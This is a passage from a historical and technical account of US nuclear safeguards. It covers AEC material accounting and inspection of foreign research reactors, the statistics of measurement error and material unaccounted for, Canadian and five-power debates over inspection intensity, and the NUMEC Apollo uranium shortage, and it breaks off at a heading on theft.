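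The disadvantage was the delay of several years before the fuel came back. Some balances may never have closed in this way. Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree explain in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material* that fuel returned from foreign research reactors is still at US government sites and still appears in the national accounts. If nobody has dissolved a fuel element, its uranium content is still the reactor operator's estimate.

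### The AEC's accounts at home

The AEC developed this method in its own plants before applying it abroad. Until 1954 the US government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and the AEC and the contractors who ran its plants and laboratories at government expense held nearly all of it. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the AEC had these contractors measure and record the material they received, produced and removed, and take physical inventories. The AEC wanted to know where in a plant losses occurred so that someone could investigate and perhaps stop them.

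Money was an important motive for accounting for nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Material Control and Accounting* explains that the material was valuable and that the AEC had a financial duty to track it as it lent it out. The agency compares the method to keeping a bank account, except that uranium, like gold, has to be weighed and assayed. Security was also a motive. In the first years after the war the material was secret, and the National Research Council notes that federal authorities investigated any apparent loss as a possible threat to national security.

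The financial side became more prominent after 1954, when private companies could hold the government's uranium. In 1955, the year of the first agreements for cooperation, the AEC decided it did not need detailed accounting rules for these companies. It reasoned that prudent businessmen would look after material they had to pay for if they lost it, and that severe criminal penalties would deter theft. The companies had to keep records of receipts, inventory and transfers. According to the General Accounting Office, it was January 1967 before the AEC approved a rule requiring certain companies to take a physical inventory at least once a year.

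The leases to Japan, with their daily balances and charges for lost uranium, were based on similar reasoning, which was less convincing for a foreign government. A company that loses uranium pays for it and gets nothing in return, but a government that diverts uranium may want it far more than the money. At the end of 1966, by the General Accounting Office's figures, an American fuel plant held about 1,625 kilograms of U-235 worth about $19.5 million, or $12,000 a kilogram. The IAEA later chose 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. At the 1966 price, that much "lost" uranium would have cost a government $300,000.

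## How the Atomic Energy Commission audited the books

Charging for losses was not enough, so the AEC also had to check the accounts. According to the progress report that Lay circulated, American inspectors were visiting reactors of up to 100 megawatts thermal by mid-1959. The AEC and the State Department expected "periodic visits and audits" to be enough for another year or two. In July 1965 the AEC's Division of International Affairs described a typical inspection for Congress but cautioned that practice varied.

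An inspector can check whether a country's books are consistent by comparing them with one another and with the AEC's. Consistent books can still be false, so somebody also has to look at the uranium, a step auditors call verification. AEC inspectors did both on the same trip, usually after the American embassy had given the host country up to three weeks' notice. Downing (1968), in *International Inspections in the U.S.*, notes that the United States adopted the IAEA's safeguards procedures for its bilateral inspections where appropriate.

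### The comparison in Washington

Suppose a country has bought 10.0 kilograms of U-235 from the AEC, as oxide powder enriched to 90 percent. A small plant has made most of the powder into fuel elements for a research reactor, and the country's material balance report accounts for it like this:

| Entry | U-235, in kilograms |
|---|---|
| Received from the United States | 10.0 |
| Forty fuel elements, sent to the reactor | 8.0 |
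| Powder still at the plant | 1.7 |
| Lost in processing | 0.3 |

AEC staff prepared for a visit by comparing the country's material accounting reports with the AEC's own records. They also used the reports to work out where the material was and where inspectors had to go. They recorded any differences in their workpapers (an auditor's notes of points to settle), along with the quantity and type of every American shipment to the country. If the AEC's books showed a shipment of 10.1 kilograms and the country reported 10, staff would note the 0.1 kilogram difference, which might be a typing error or a parcel still at sea on the date of the report.

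The two figures in the example match, but this confirms only the top line. The AEC kept no record of what the plant did with the powder, so it had to rely on the country's own report for the other three entries.

Staff paid particular attention to losses. They read the country's explanation for each loss, compared the amount with past losses in similar processes, and noted any that looked too large in the workpapers. The plant in the example has processed 8.3 kilograms and lost 0.3, or about 3.6 percent. If similar plants had usually lost about 1 percent, the inspectors would ask about the extra 0.2 kilograms or so when they arrived. The country was supposed to report any unusual loss immediately, such as one from an accident, and the AEC could then carry out a special inspection.

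Comparing losses was a useful test because it did not require any American record of the plant's work, but it was imprecise. A new plant with inexperienced staff may well lose more material than an established one, and a plant that lost half a percent could report 1 percent without attracting attention.

### Three sets of books

Abroad, the inspectors started with the country's central records, if it kept any, and compared them with the AEC's. They discussed the differences with officials and asked about recent movements of material, which could change where they went next. At each reactor, plant or laboratory, they then compared the facility's records with both other sets.

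In the example, the ministry's books show forty elements at the reactor, but the reactor's ledger lists thirty-eight. The reactor's manager explains that two elements arrived with bent plates and went back to the plant. The plant's ledger records their return, but nobody told the ministry. The inspectors have found a mistake in the country's report without examining any fuel.

The auditors have not yet confirmed the manager's explanation, because it rests entirely on the country's own paperwork. A ministry may also compile its books from the facilities' reports, so agreement between the two may show only that a clerk copied the figures correctly. Of the records compared, only the AEC's shipping records came from outside the country.

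In the paper that contained their reporting form, Canadian officials gave rough figures for how much diversion stricter checks could detect. Wershof (1958), of Canada's mission in Vienna, sent the paper to the Americans. The officials repeated a suggestion that a simple audit of operating records might detect the diversion of 25 percent of the material in a reactor complex. Adding spot checks by travelling inspectors would lower the detection limit to between 5 and 10 percent. The paper does not derive either figure, so they are probably best taken as informed guesses.

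The Canadians wanted inspectors to choose items from a report at random and check them against the country's records and the material itself. If those items were correct, Canada would assume that the whole report was accurate. This would save a lot of work, but a random sample can easily miss a small loss. If three elements out of a hundred were missing and an inspector looked for ten at random, the inspector would have about a 73 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. AEC inspectors counted all the elements they could reach and used samples for the slower tests.

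### Checking fresh fuel and powder

Each physical check could confirm a particular kind of entry. Some measured an amount, while others showed only that something was present or had been running.

| Check | Entry it could test | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Piece count | Number of elements or containers | An amount, in whole items |
| Serial numbers | Identity of each element | Which elements were present |
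| Weighing | Weight of powder, metal or solution | An amount, though not of U-235 |
| Analysis of samples in US laboratories | Uranium content and enrichment | An amount of U-235, when combined with the weight |
| Gamma spectrometry of fresh plates or powder | U-235 content | An amount |
| Gamma spectrometry of scrap | Description of the contents | Presence of enriched uranium |
| Coolant flow and temperature | Reactor power | An amount, from the operator's instruments |
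| Strip charts | Power history, and so U-235 consumed | An amount, from the operator's instruments |
| Control rod settings | Fuel in the core | A sign of change, with no figure in grams |
| Glow or radiation from a used element | Listing of the element as used | Past use in a running reactor |
| Gamma rays around the reactor | Operation at power | That the reactor was running |

At a reactor, the inspectors usually began in cold storage, where the staff kept material that had not been in the core. In the example, cold storage holds eight elements. The inspectors count them and, where the shipping papers list serial numbers, use those to confirm that these are the elements the plant sent. They can also trace each serial number to the plant's figure for the U-235 in that element, but they cannot tell from the number whether the uranium is still inside.

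The inspectors used a gamma spectrometer to check the U-235 content of selected elements. U-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy as it decays. The instrument measures the intensity of those rays, and the inspector compares it with the reading from a similar object that contains a known amount of U-235. If an element listed at 200 grams gave three-quarters of the reading from a 200-gram reference element, it would appear to contain only about 150 grams. *Development of Portable Gamma Spectrometers for Safeguards Use* (Sheen and Sheen, 1967) describes a model for the AEC's international division that was small enough to carry abroad. The main unit was about the size of a briefcase and ran for up to 20 hours on its battery.

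The comparison works only if the two objects are similar. Uranium absorbs many of its own gamma rays, so most of the rays that reach the instrument from a thick lump come from near its surface. Tubbs (1967), in *The Use of Gamma Spectrometry in International Safeguards*, reviewed about three years of AEC inspections. The spectrometers had given useful quantitative results for fuel plates, plate cores, powders and complete plate-type elements, but only qualitative results for scrap and certain mixtures and solutions.

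At the fuel plant, the inspectors find the two bent elements and check their serial numbers, which confirms the reactor manager's explanation. They then weigh the powder. If it is 88 percent uranium, 1.7 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment should come to about 2.15 kilograms of powder. A correct weight is reassuring but does not confirm the enrichment, because a can of natural uranium oxide could weigh the same.

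The inspectors took samples back to AEC laboratories to test the uranium content and enrichment. This was probably their strongest check, since the country could not influence the analysis once it had handed over the sample. They also watched the plant's chemists analyse samples, which gave a quicker answer but left the operator in charge of the equipment. AEC staff had pointed out in February 1965 that loose material was much easier to sample than finished fuel. Sampling a finished fuel element meant cutting it up, which nobody wanted to do because the elements were expensive.

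To explain the losses, the plant manager shows the inspectors a drum of scrap and says it contains the 0.3 kilograms. The spectrometer detects enriched uranium in the drum, so the explanation is possible. But the reading cannot show whether the drum holds 0.3 kilograms or 0.1, and scrap is hard to sample. The inspectors have to leave the item open in their workpapers until the plant recovers the uranium.

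### Checking used fuel and a running reactor

The spectrometer was much less useful once an element had been in the core, because radiation from fission products swamps the gamma rays from U-235. Measuring used fuel without dissolving it was still a research problem. *Nondestructive Analyses of Irradiated MITR Fuel By Gamma-Ray Spectroscopy* (Sovka and Rasmussen, 1965) describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop detectors for this, using fuel from its own research reactor. Sovka submitted the work as a doctoral thesis.

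In the example, six used elements are in a storage pool. The inspectors would count them and look for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that intensely radioactive fuel produces in water. Where possible, they would also have an element moved close to the surface and observe how much the radiation there increased. Both signs indicate that an element has been in a running reactor and is not a dummy added to make up the count, but they don't show how much U-235 is left.

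The glow also fades as the fuel cools. A photograph in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966) shows fuel from a production reactor at Savannah River, South Carolina. Fuel just out of the reactor is the brightest, and fuel that has cooled for three and a half months is barely visible. An inspector therefore could not conclude much from seeing no glow in an old element.

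The other twenty-four elements are in the core, and inspectors usually could not measure the material in an operating core directly. If the reactor sat in an open pool, they could look down through the water and count the elements. Otherwise they relied on indirect signs, such as the settings of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and keep the power steady. A core that has lost fuel needs its rods pulled further out, so the inspectors could compare the settings with past experience. They also sometimes had fuel elements interchanged to see how the settings changed. An element with much less U-235 than its card showed should have changed the settings noticeably.

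An inspector who visited during a fuel change could avoid some of this guesswork by counting the elements as they left the core. At talks in London, Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States favoured timing visits to coincide with fuel changes as far as possible, according to the summary in *Five-Power Discussions* (1959).

To check how much U-235 the reactor had consumed, the inspectors needed to know its power output over time. They could read the main power meter and independently calculate the power from the cooling water's flow and temperature rise. These methods gave the power on the day of the visit. For earlier months, the inspectors examined selected periods on strip charts, long rolls of paper on which a pen recorded the instrument readings.

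Suppose the operator reported 8 megawatt-days for March. The chart shows the reactor running at 1 megawatt for eight hours on each of 24 days, which is 192 megawatt-hours, or 8 megawatt-days, so it supports the reported figure. At 1.25 grams per megawatt-day, the reactor consumed 10 grams of U-235 that month.

This was closer to another comparison of records than to verification, because the chart and the meters belonged to the operator. Inspectors watched the instruments being calibrated when they could, which gave them some protection against a faulty gauge. They also took readings with their own gamma-ray detectors along the cooling circuit and at the beam ports, the openings through which researchers draw radiation out of the reactor. These independent readings confirmed that the reactor was running at power but could not establish the power level.

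The Canadian paper that Wershof sent suggests a better check, using radiation monitors in the reactor to measure its total power production. An inspector could then have checked production over the whole period between visits without relying on the operator's charts, provided nobody had interfered with the monitors.

At research reactors and laboratories, the inspectors finished by reviewing the experiments in detail to make sure none served a military purpose. They could not have learned this from the accounts, since a reactor uses the same amount of uranium whether the experiment is civil or military.

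The used fuel could not be measured exactly until a reprocessing plant dissolved it, and the AEC was still working out how to inspect such plants. In its report on its work in 1966, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said it had urged the AEC to develop a manual of procedures for detecting diversion at these plants. The AEC gave the job of writing it to Nuclear Fuel Services, which ran a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. According to Downing, the IAEA stationed a ten-man team at that plant when it processed fuel from the Yankee reactor in August and September 1967.

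## Measurement error and the smallest diversion an audit could find

The fuel plant in the earlier example ended its year half a kilogram of U-235 short. Before asking anyone to explain the shortage, an inspector would need to calculate how large a discrepancy measurement error alone could produce. The same calculation gives the smallest diversion that an audit is likely to find.

### Random and systematic error

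Suppose the plant's 100 kilograms of receipts arrive in 100 cans, each holding 1 kilogram of U-235. A chemist's result might be 20 grams too high for one can and 15 grams too low for the next, because samples differ slightly and instruments fluctuate. Statisticians describe this scatter, called random error, by a standard error, the distance from the true value within which about two-thirds of results fall. About 95 percent fall within two standard errors.

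Random error in a total grows with the square root of the number of measurements, because high results partly cancel low ones. If the standard error is 20 grams for one can, it is only 200 grams for the total of 100 cans.

Systematic error shifts every result in the same direction. If nobody notices that a balance reads 2 grams too high, the total for 100 cans will be 200 grams too high. A random error of 20 grams per can would produce an error of about the same size in the total. With 1,000 cans, the random error in the total would grow to about 630 grams and the systematic error to 2,000 grams. Weighing every can again on the same balance would reduce the random error but not the systematic error.

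Carleton Bingham gave real examples in the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory course. A chemist who converts uranium to an oxide and weighs the oxide has to multiply the weight by the fraction that is uranium. This fraction depends on the enrichment, because U-235 atoms are lighter than U-238 atoms, and it differs by nearly 0.2 percent between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Using the wrong fraction for the plant's receipts would make the total wrong by nearly 0.2 kilograms, and repeating the analysis would not reduce the error. The oxide's composition also varies with the pressure of oxygen during heating, so two laboratories at different altitudes can get different results from the same uranium.

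Bingham warned that this method usually gives high precision but not always high accuracy, meaning that a laboratory's repeated results may agree closely with one another and still be wrong. In a 1978 comparison of uranium dioxide measurements, 80 percent of the participants had a relative difference of 0.10 percent or less, and all were within 0.25 percent, which is a quarter of a kilogram on 100 kilograms of uranium.

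A plant has to use different methods to measure the powder it receives, the finished elements it ships and the scrap it keeps, and the supplier may have measured the receipts. A systematic error can therefore affect one term in the balance without affecting the others. Such an error remains in the MUF and builds up, whereas one that affected every term equally would mostly cancel, because almost as much uranium leaves the plant as enters it. If the plant overstated its receipts by 0.2 kilograms every year, it would appear to have lost one kilogram after five years, while a random error of 0.2 kilograms a year would typically add up to about 0.45 kilograms.

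### The limit of error

The plant's MUF combines five quantities, each with its own error. Suppose they have the following standard errors, in kilograms of U-235:

| Term | Amount | Standard error | Standard error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 40.0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Receipts | 100.0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Shipments | 110.0 | 0.22 | 0.0484 |
| Measured losses | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
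| Ending physical inventory | 29.0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Total | | | 0.1309 |

If the errors are independent, meaning that a high result for one term makes a high result for another no more likely, their squares add. The standard error of the MUF is the square root of the total:

√(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.22² + 0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.36 kilograms

The squared measurement errors add even for quantities that the accountant subtracts, so a small amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) is hard to measure accurately. When the plant subtracts 139.5 kilograms from 140.0, the remaining half kilogram includes the errors in both figures.

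The standard error depends mostly on the largest measurement errors. If the plant measured its losses perfectly, the standard error would fall only from 0.36 to 0.35 kilograms. Halving the errors in receipts and shipments would reduce it to 0.25 kilograms.

The limit of error is usually two standard errors, or 0.72 kilograms here. If no uranium is missing, the MUF should fall between −0.72 and +0.72 kilograms in about 95 years out of 100. The plant's MUF of 0.5 kilograms is within that limit. Measurement error alone would produce a shortage at least that large about one year in twelve, so an inspector would have no good reason to accuse anyone.

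The inspector also could not conclude that all the uranium was there. The measured shortage of 0.5 kilograms is consistent with no loss, but also with a real loss of up to about 1.2 kilograms that measurement errors partly hid.

### False alarms and missed diversions

Suppose inspectors investigate whenever the plant's shortage exceeds 0.72 kilograms, and somebody removes 1 kilogram. The measured MUF will probably be near 1 kilogram, with the same standard error of 0.36 kilograms. It will exceed 0.72 kilograms about 78 percent of the time, so the inspectors will miss the loss about one time in five.

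They could catch more losses by investigating smaller shortages, but they would also investigate more honest plants:

| Shortage that triggers an investigation | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of detecting a 0.5 kg loss | Chance of detecting a 1 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 kg | 20% | 71% | 97% |
| 0.60 kg | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.72 kg | 2% | 27% | 78% |
| 1.09 kg | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |

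Only better measurements can improve both figures at once. Without them, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, which depends on the consequences of an alarm. Within one company, an alarm may lead to another week of cleaning out pipes, while between two governments it could lead to an accusation.

The IAEA later chose a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent and a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Setting the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors gives inspectors a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 2.93 standard errors, or about 1.06 kilograms at the example plant.

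Some specialists have suggested halving the alarm level at plants that handle bulk material and accepting false alarms in about a fifth of balances. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this workable, since an alarm would lead only to a more thorough search for the cause. But it warned that inspectors who saw too many false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously, and could then miss more diversions than before.

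### Larger plants

If the plant handled ten times as much uranium with the same percentage errors, the standard error would be 3.6 kilograms and the limit of error about 7 kilograms. A loss of 1 kilogram would then trigger an investigation only about 4 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been lost.

The tenfold increase assumes that errors grow in proportion to the amount of uranium, as systematic errors do. If all the errors were random and the plant made ten times as many measurements, the limit would rise only to about 2.3 kilograms. A real plant's limit would fall between these two values, and finding systematic errors would become more important as the plant grew.

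Until the mid-1980s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA's goal at reprocessing plants was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 3.3 percent of a plant's yearly throughput, whichever was larger. The percentage came from an assumed measurement error of 1 percent. The goal stayed at 8 kilograms for plants that processed up to about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year. For an 800-tonne plant like the one Japan was building at Rokkasho, the same rule would set the goal at more than 200 kilograms, enough for about two dozen bombs.

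The IAEA has since dropped that goal and looked for better methods, such as estimating the plutonium inside a plant every day or every week. As of 1995, nobody had shown that these methods could detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a plant that large. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

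All these calculations depend on knowing the size of the errors, and the best source is usually the plant itself. If the fuel plant's managers said their standard error was 0.50 kilograms instead of 0.36, the limit of error would rise to 1 kilogram, and a shortage of 0.9 kilograms would no longer look suspicious. Careless measurement therefore allows a plant to lose more uranium without raising suspicion. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the data on errors at reprocessing plants were often so incomplete or poor that inspectors rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator. The IAEA later began to estimate operators' errors itself by comparing its own results with theirs on identical samples.

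Inspectors' measurements have errors too. Nuclear Engineering International gives a typical uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent for instruments that measure an item without destroying it, such as gamma spectrometers, and 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis. A spectrometer that read 5 percent high on every can would overstate the plant's closing stock by about 1.5 kilograms, twice the limit of error. An inspector could use such a spectrometer to find an empty can, but not to detect a few grams missing from each can.

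### The Canadian estimates of 1958

American and Canadian officials had to choose a system of inspection before they had much experience of any of this. The Canadian Government's 1958 paper set its rough figures for the two kinds of audit beside one for resident inspectors:

| Form of control | Smallest diversion it could detect |
|---|---|
| Audit of operating records alone | 25% |
| Periodic audit of the material, with spot checks by travelling inspectors | 5–10% |
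| Large resident staff of inspectors | 2–3% |

The Canadians gave one technical reason why an audit could not do much better than 5 percent. Even an operator who knew a reactor's characteristics, its power and how long the uranium had been inside often could not predict the plutonium produced to within 5 percent. An auditor who compared a reprocessing plant's output with the amount expected from the reactor's logbook would find it hard to tell a 3 percent theft from an error in the prediction. The Canadians added that staff who falsified their records and instruments could make the margin much larger.

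To see what the percentages meant in bombs, the Canadians compared two of their own reactors. NRX, a large research reactor, produced 9 kilograms of plutonium a year. A planned CANDU power reactor would produce 185 kilograms. They assumed that a weapon needed 10 kilograms. The times below follow from those figures:

| Share of plutonium taken | NRX, amount a year | NRX, time to get 10 kg | CANDU, amount a year | CANDU, time to get 10 kg |
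|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 kg | 56 years | 3.7 kg | 2.7 years |
| 5% | 0.45 kg | 22 years | 9.25 kg | 13 months |
| 10% | 0.9 kg | 11 years | 18.5 kg | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 2.25 kg | 4.4 years | 46.25 kg | 2.6 months |

An audit with spot checks looks adequate for a reactor like NRX, because a government would have to divert plutonium for more than a decade to get enough for one bomb, and it would probably find an easier way. For a single CANDU, the same audit could miss enough for one or two bombs a year. Even resident inspectors could not eliminate this problem, since 2 percent of the plutonium output of five such reactors is 18.5 kilograms a year. Using the IAEA's present figure of 8 kilograms for a bomb would shorten every time in the table by a fifth.

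### The AEC's 2 to 3 percent and the 200-gram rule

AEC staff gave Congress a similar figure in February 1965. Postwar disarmament studies had concluded that a sufficiently intensive control system could detect diversions almost as small as the measurement errors, which people generally put at 2 or 3 percent. Such a system would need many inspectors and a lot of equipment, and a less intensive one would be less likely to detect losses of that size. It is encouraging that this figure agrees with the Canadian estimate for resident inspectors, but the two may not be independent, since American and Canadian officials had been discussing safeguards for years.

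The IAEA used an absolute amount instead of a percentage to decide how often to inspect reactors of up to 100 megawatts thermal. The rule came from an American proposal that the Pacific Northwest Laboratories had helped develop. Under the rule, inspectors visited often enough to detect the diversion of 200 grams of fissionable material between visits, with a maximum of six visits a year at 100 megawatts. The AEC scheduled its own bilateral inspections by the same criteria.

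An absolute amount makes more sense than a percentage, because a bomb needs a certain number of kilograms whatever the size of the reactor. But 200 grams was an ambitious target. A reactor that runs on natural or slightly enriched uranium produces roughly 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A 100-megawatt reactor of this kind, running three-quarters of the time, would produce about 27 kilograms a year, or 4.6 kilograms between visits. Two hundred grams is about 4 percent of that, less than the 5 percent error the Canadians expected in predictions of plutonium output. Inspectors could hardly have detected such a small loss from the operating records. They would have had to count the fuel elements, which involves no measurement error as long as nobody has opened or replaced any.

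If inspectors did meet the target, a government that took slightly less than 200 grams between visits would get about 1.2 kilograms a year and need more than eight years to collect 10 kilograms.

The number 200 also appears in the first IAEA safeguards rules, which the State Department summarised for American embassies in *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960). A country could hold up to 200 grams of pure U-235 or plutonium from the IAEA, or an equivalent amount of less enriched uranium, before safeguards applied. The rules also exempted some reactors of less than 3 megawatts thermal, up to a total of 6 megawatts per country. The United States had wanted at least nominal safeguards on every reactor. At 1 gram per megawatt-day, 6 megawatts of exempt reactors could produce about 1.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the exemption was more generous than the inspection target.

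### Canada's case for the lighter audit

The Canadians estimated how many bombs each system might miss, then recommended the audit with spot checks. They thought these estimates meant little except in the very short run. No system could rule out a secret bomb, and nobody could accept even one calmly, so they saw no sense in choosing a system by the number it might miss. They thought safeguards should make it unlikely that a government could escape detection in the long run, and that a supplier with serious doubts about a country's good faith should refuse to sell to it at all.

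They also argued that a government determined to have a bomb would probably seize its reactors and plutonium openly, which no inspector could prevent, rather than risk exposure by stealing small amounts for years. This is less reassuring than they made it sound, because slow diversion lets a government avoid warning everyone and losing its foreign fuel supply, as it would if it seized its plants.

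The rest of the case was about money and politics. Canadian officials could do the work alongside their normal duties, and travel would cost only $10,000 to $20,000 a year. Resident inspectors would be expensive and might cause friction with their hosts. According to the Canadian Government, India, Sweden and France had already cut back their nuclear programmes or begun costly production of their own to avoid buying material under safeguards. Other sellers would soon offer uranium without conditions. If strict safeguards drove customers to those sellers, Canada would keep better accounts of the uranium it sold, but that would be a smaller share of the world's supply. The officials also noted that Canada would be embarrassed if it imposed strict inspections on some of its closest friends and most countries later refused to accept them.

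The Canadians recognised that if everyone knows an audit cannot detect a loss of less than 5 percent, a recipient can treat 5 percent as an allowance. At the fuel plant, for example, the managers see the MUF before anyone else does. If measurement error made their figures show 0.3 kilograms more uranium than the books one year, they could remove 0.3 kilograms and report a MUF of zero without falsifying any entries.

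Diverting less than the limit of error would still be risky. A government that took uranium regularly would risk detection each time and could not be sure what its measurement errors would be. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that, with the alarm set for 5 percent false alarms, a loss of one standard error has a 26 percent chance of triggering it. If a plant lost that much every year for twenty years, inspectors could expect about five alarms, compared with one at a plant with no diversion. Most governments would probably find that risk unattractive if discovery had serious consequences.

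This reply is fairly strong against steady diversion when the errors are random and the managers cannot choose when to act, but weaker when they can wait for a favourable year. It also fails to deal with systematic error. A slightly inaccurate scale would produce the same run of alarms as a slow theft, and inspectors who had traced the first few alarms to the scale might blame it for the rest. Even a perfectly enforced limit applies only to a given period. As the Office of Technology Assessment points out, a state can still divert the same total by taking longer, although the delay is of some use to everyone else.

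AEC staff also counted on deterrence, but the Canadian case relied on it much more because the audit it recommended could miss so much diverted material at a large reactor.

### The American position in 1959

American officials made a similar argument at the talks in London in February and March 1959, though without committing their government. According to the summary in *Five-Power Discussions*, safeguards were meant "to buy time" until East and West could agree on wider controls, perhaps over all production of bomb material, rather than to be foolproof. The summary sets no percentage of diverted material that inspectors should be able to detect, but it gives the minimum number of visits the five governments would accept: one a year for reactors below 10 megawatts, three for those from 10 to 40 megawatts, and six for those from 40 to 100. Reactors below 100 megawatts would not need resident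 inspectors.

The five agreed to leave larger reactors and reprocessing plants until later, since none under safeguards would be operating for several years. But they insisted that stricter measures would be necessary then, and that agreements signed in the meantime must allow for them. In effect they adopted Canada's audit for reactors like NRX and postponed the decision on reactors like CANDU, where the audit was weakest according to the Canadian figures.

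The Americans also saw a risk in too few inspections. On 10 March, American and Canadian representatives met Roger Smith, who was drafting the IAEA's safeguards rules, and presented the ideas from the London talks as their personal views. Smith planned to tie the number of visits closely to a reactor's output. The representatives warned that this could mean too few visits to smaller reactors of 10 to 40 megawatts, according to *Safeguards*, a dispatch from the U.S. Embassy in Vienna to Washington. They also asked the IAEA's staff not to mention the London talks, in case other governments concluded that five suppliers were writing the rules.

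Support for even this much was uncertain. The Australian Prime Minister's Department (1959) noted in May that the project had begun in late 1957 as a "strict and uniform set" of safeguards among the five, and advised that Australia did not need to commit itself yet.

Governments began considering safeguards for larger reactors in 1963. The following year, the IAEA's members accepted in principle the use of resident inspectors and unannounced visits, and AEC staff told Congress that large reactors and reprocessing plants might need both.

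## What unaccounted material turned out to mean

American officials described nuclear material as unaccounted for in two different situations. Sometimes a plant's staff took a physical inventory and found less uranium than the books showed, which could mean theft. At other times the United States had a record of sending uranium abroad but no record of where it was now. In those cases the holder might know exactly where it was, and the American record might be missing only because nobody had asked.

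The best-documented plant shortage of these years arose inside the United States, under the AEC's own inspectors.

### The shortage at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran a plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, which made uranium compounds for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. In September 1962 it agreed to make coated fuel particles for the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, a contractor in the government's nuclear rocket programme. It received about 1,013 kilograms of U-235, in uranium enriched to about 93 percent, and delivered about 713 kilograms as finished product. It had to return or pay for the other 300 kilograms. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later asked the General Accounting Office to review the case, and GAO (1967) reconstructed events from company and AEC files.

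The first clear sign of trouble came in September 1964, when the books showed 274.2 kilograms of uranium on hand under the Westinghouse contract but AEC inspectors found only 185.8. They told NUMEC that its shortages were larger than the AEC could accept, but that some of the discrepancies might soon disappear because the plant had kept running during the count. NUMEC, which had just appointed a new person to keep the accounts, got more time. In December the AEC and NUMEC cancelled the rest of the survey because too many weeks had passed to finish it properly.

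NUMEC's contract required it to settle by the end of April 1965, which the company said it could not do. It suggested moving the remaining uranium to another agreement with the AEC, which would have postponed the final bill until it had processed all the scrap. The AEC agreed, on the condition that a physical inventory come first and that NUMEC pay for any losses. NUMEC had declared losses of about 33 kilograms of U-235 by then, but the inventory showed losses of about 53 kilograms.

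NUMEC rejected the figure because the AEC had left out about 700 used air filters full of uranium dust. NUMEC said that measuring the filters accurately would be extremely expensive, so it proposed recording their contents as the difference between receipts and shipments until it could reprocess them. That would have made the MUF zero by definition, and the AEC refused. NUMEC also dug up waste it had buried in 1962 and 1963 and recovered about 7.4 kilograms of U-235 from it.

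In November 1965 an AEC team reviewed the plant's history since 1957 and concluded that it had lost 178 kilograms of U-235 by the end of October, about 1.2 percent of the U-235 it had received. The team could attribute 84.2 kilograms to known causes, such as discharges into sewers and chimneys. The other 93.8 kilograms was material unaccounted for (MUF). If it was all highly enriched, it was enough for nearly four bombs by the IAEA's later figure for the amount needed to make one. But it was only about 0.6 percent of receipts, well below the 2 or 3 percent that people then generally gave for measurement error.

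### NUMEC's explanation

NUMEC wrote to the AEC in December 1965 to explain the shortage on the Westinghouse contract, which it then estimated at about 55 kilograms. Nobody had made the particles for this contract on a production scale before, and the work was extremely dusty. The company thought it could have lost as much as 30 kilograms in the process.

The rest of its explanation concerned scrap. NUMEC recovered uranium from many customers' scrap in one continuous run, then divided the recovered uranium and the losses among the contracts according to how much each had put in. It assumed a loss of 1.5 percent. When it later kept two large batches separate, it measured losses of 4.1 percent on one and about 3 percent on the other. At 3.5 percent, the 1,020 kilograms of U-235 in earlier scrap jobs would have lost about 36 kilograms instead of the 15 NUMEC declared. It could have unknowingly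 made up the 21-kilogram difference by returning some of Westinghouse's uranium to other customers. As the other contracts closed, the accumulated shortage would have ended up on the one still open.

The estimates of 30 and 21 kilograms add up to 51, close to the 55 that NUMEC needed to explain. But the company made both estimates after it knew how much it had to explain, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that they were right.

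GAO found good evidence of mixing between contracts. NUMEC had returned more uranium under the contract than it received, but about 67 kilograms less U-235, so lower-enriched uranium from other jobs must have been mixed in. An account that tracked only total uranium would have shown a surplus. Mixing could move a shortage from one contract to another, but it could not explain a shortage across the whole plant. NUMEC's explanation for that shortage depended on the claim that it had underestimated its process losses for years.

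Investigators could not determine from NUMEC's records what had happened to the missing uranium. The company had divided the plant into material balance areas, and staff filled in a slip whenever uranium moved between them. But foremen sometimes lost the slips or threw them away before anyone entered them in the ledger, and the company took inventory of the plant as a whole, not of each area. When the AEC team asked for production records to check the losses, it learned that supervisors had inadvertently destroyed many of them while cleaning up during a strike in early 1964. GAO could not establish when the uranium had gone missing or from which part of the plant.

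The AEC team said it could not be certain that nobody had diverted the uranium, but that it had found no evidence of diversion. GAO found none either and saw no reason to question the AEC's conclusion.

In November 1965 NUMEC accepted a charge of $1,134,849 for everything still outstanding on the contract. Over the following year it returned uranium worth about $301,000 and paid for the rest, a final shortage of about 67 kilograms. Including use charges and interest, it paid about $928,700 in cash. GAO thought this reasonably protected the government's financial interest, but the account was closed without anyone knowing where the missing uranium was.

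### The case for theft

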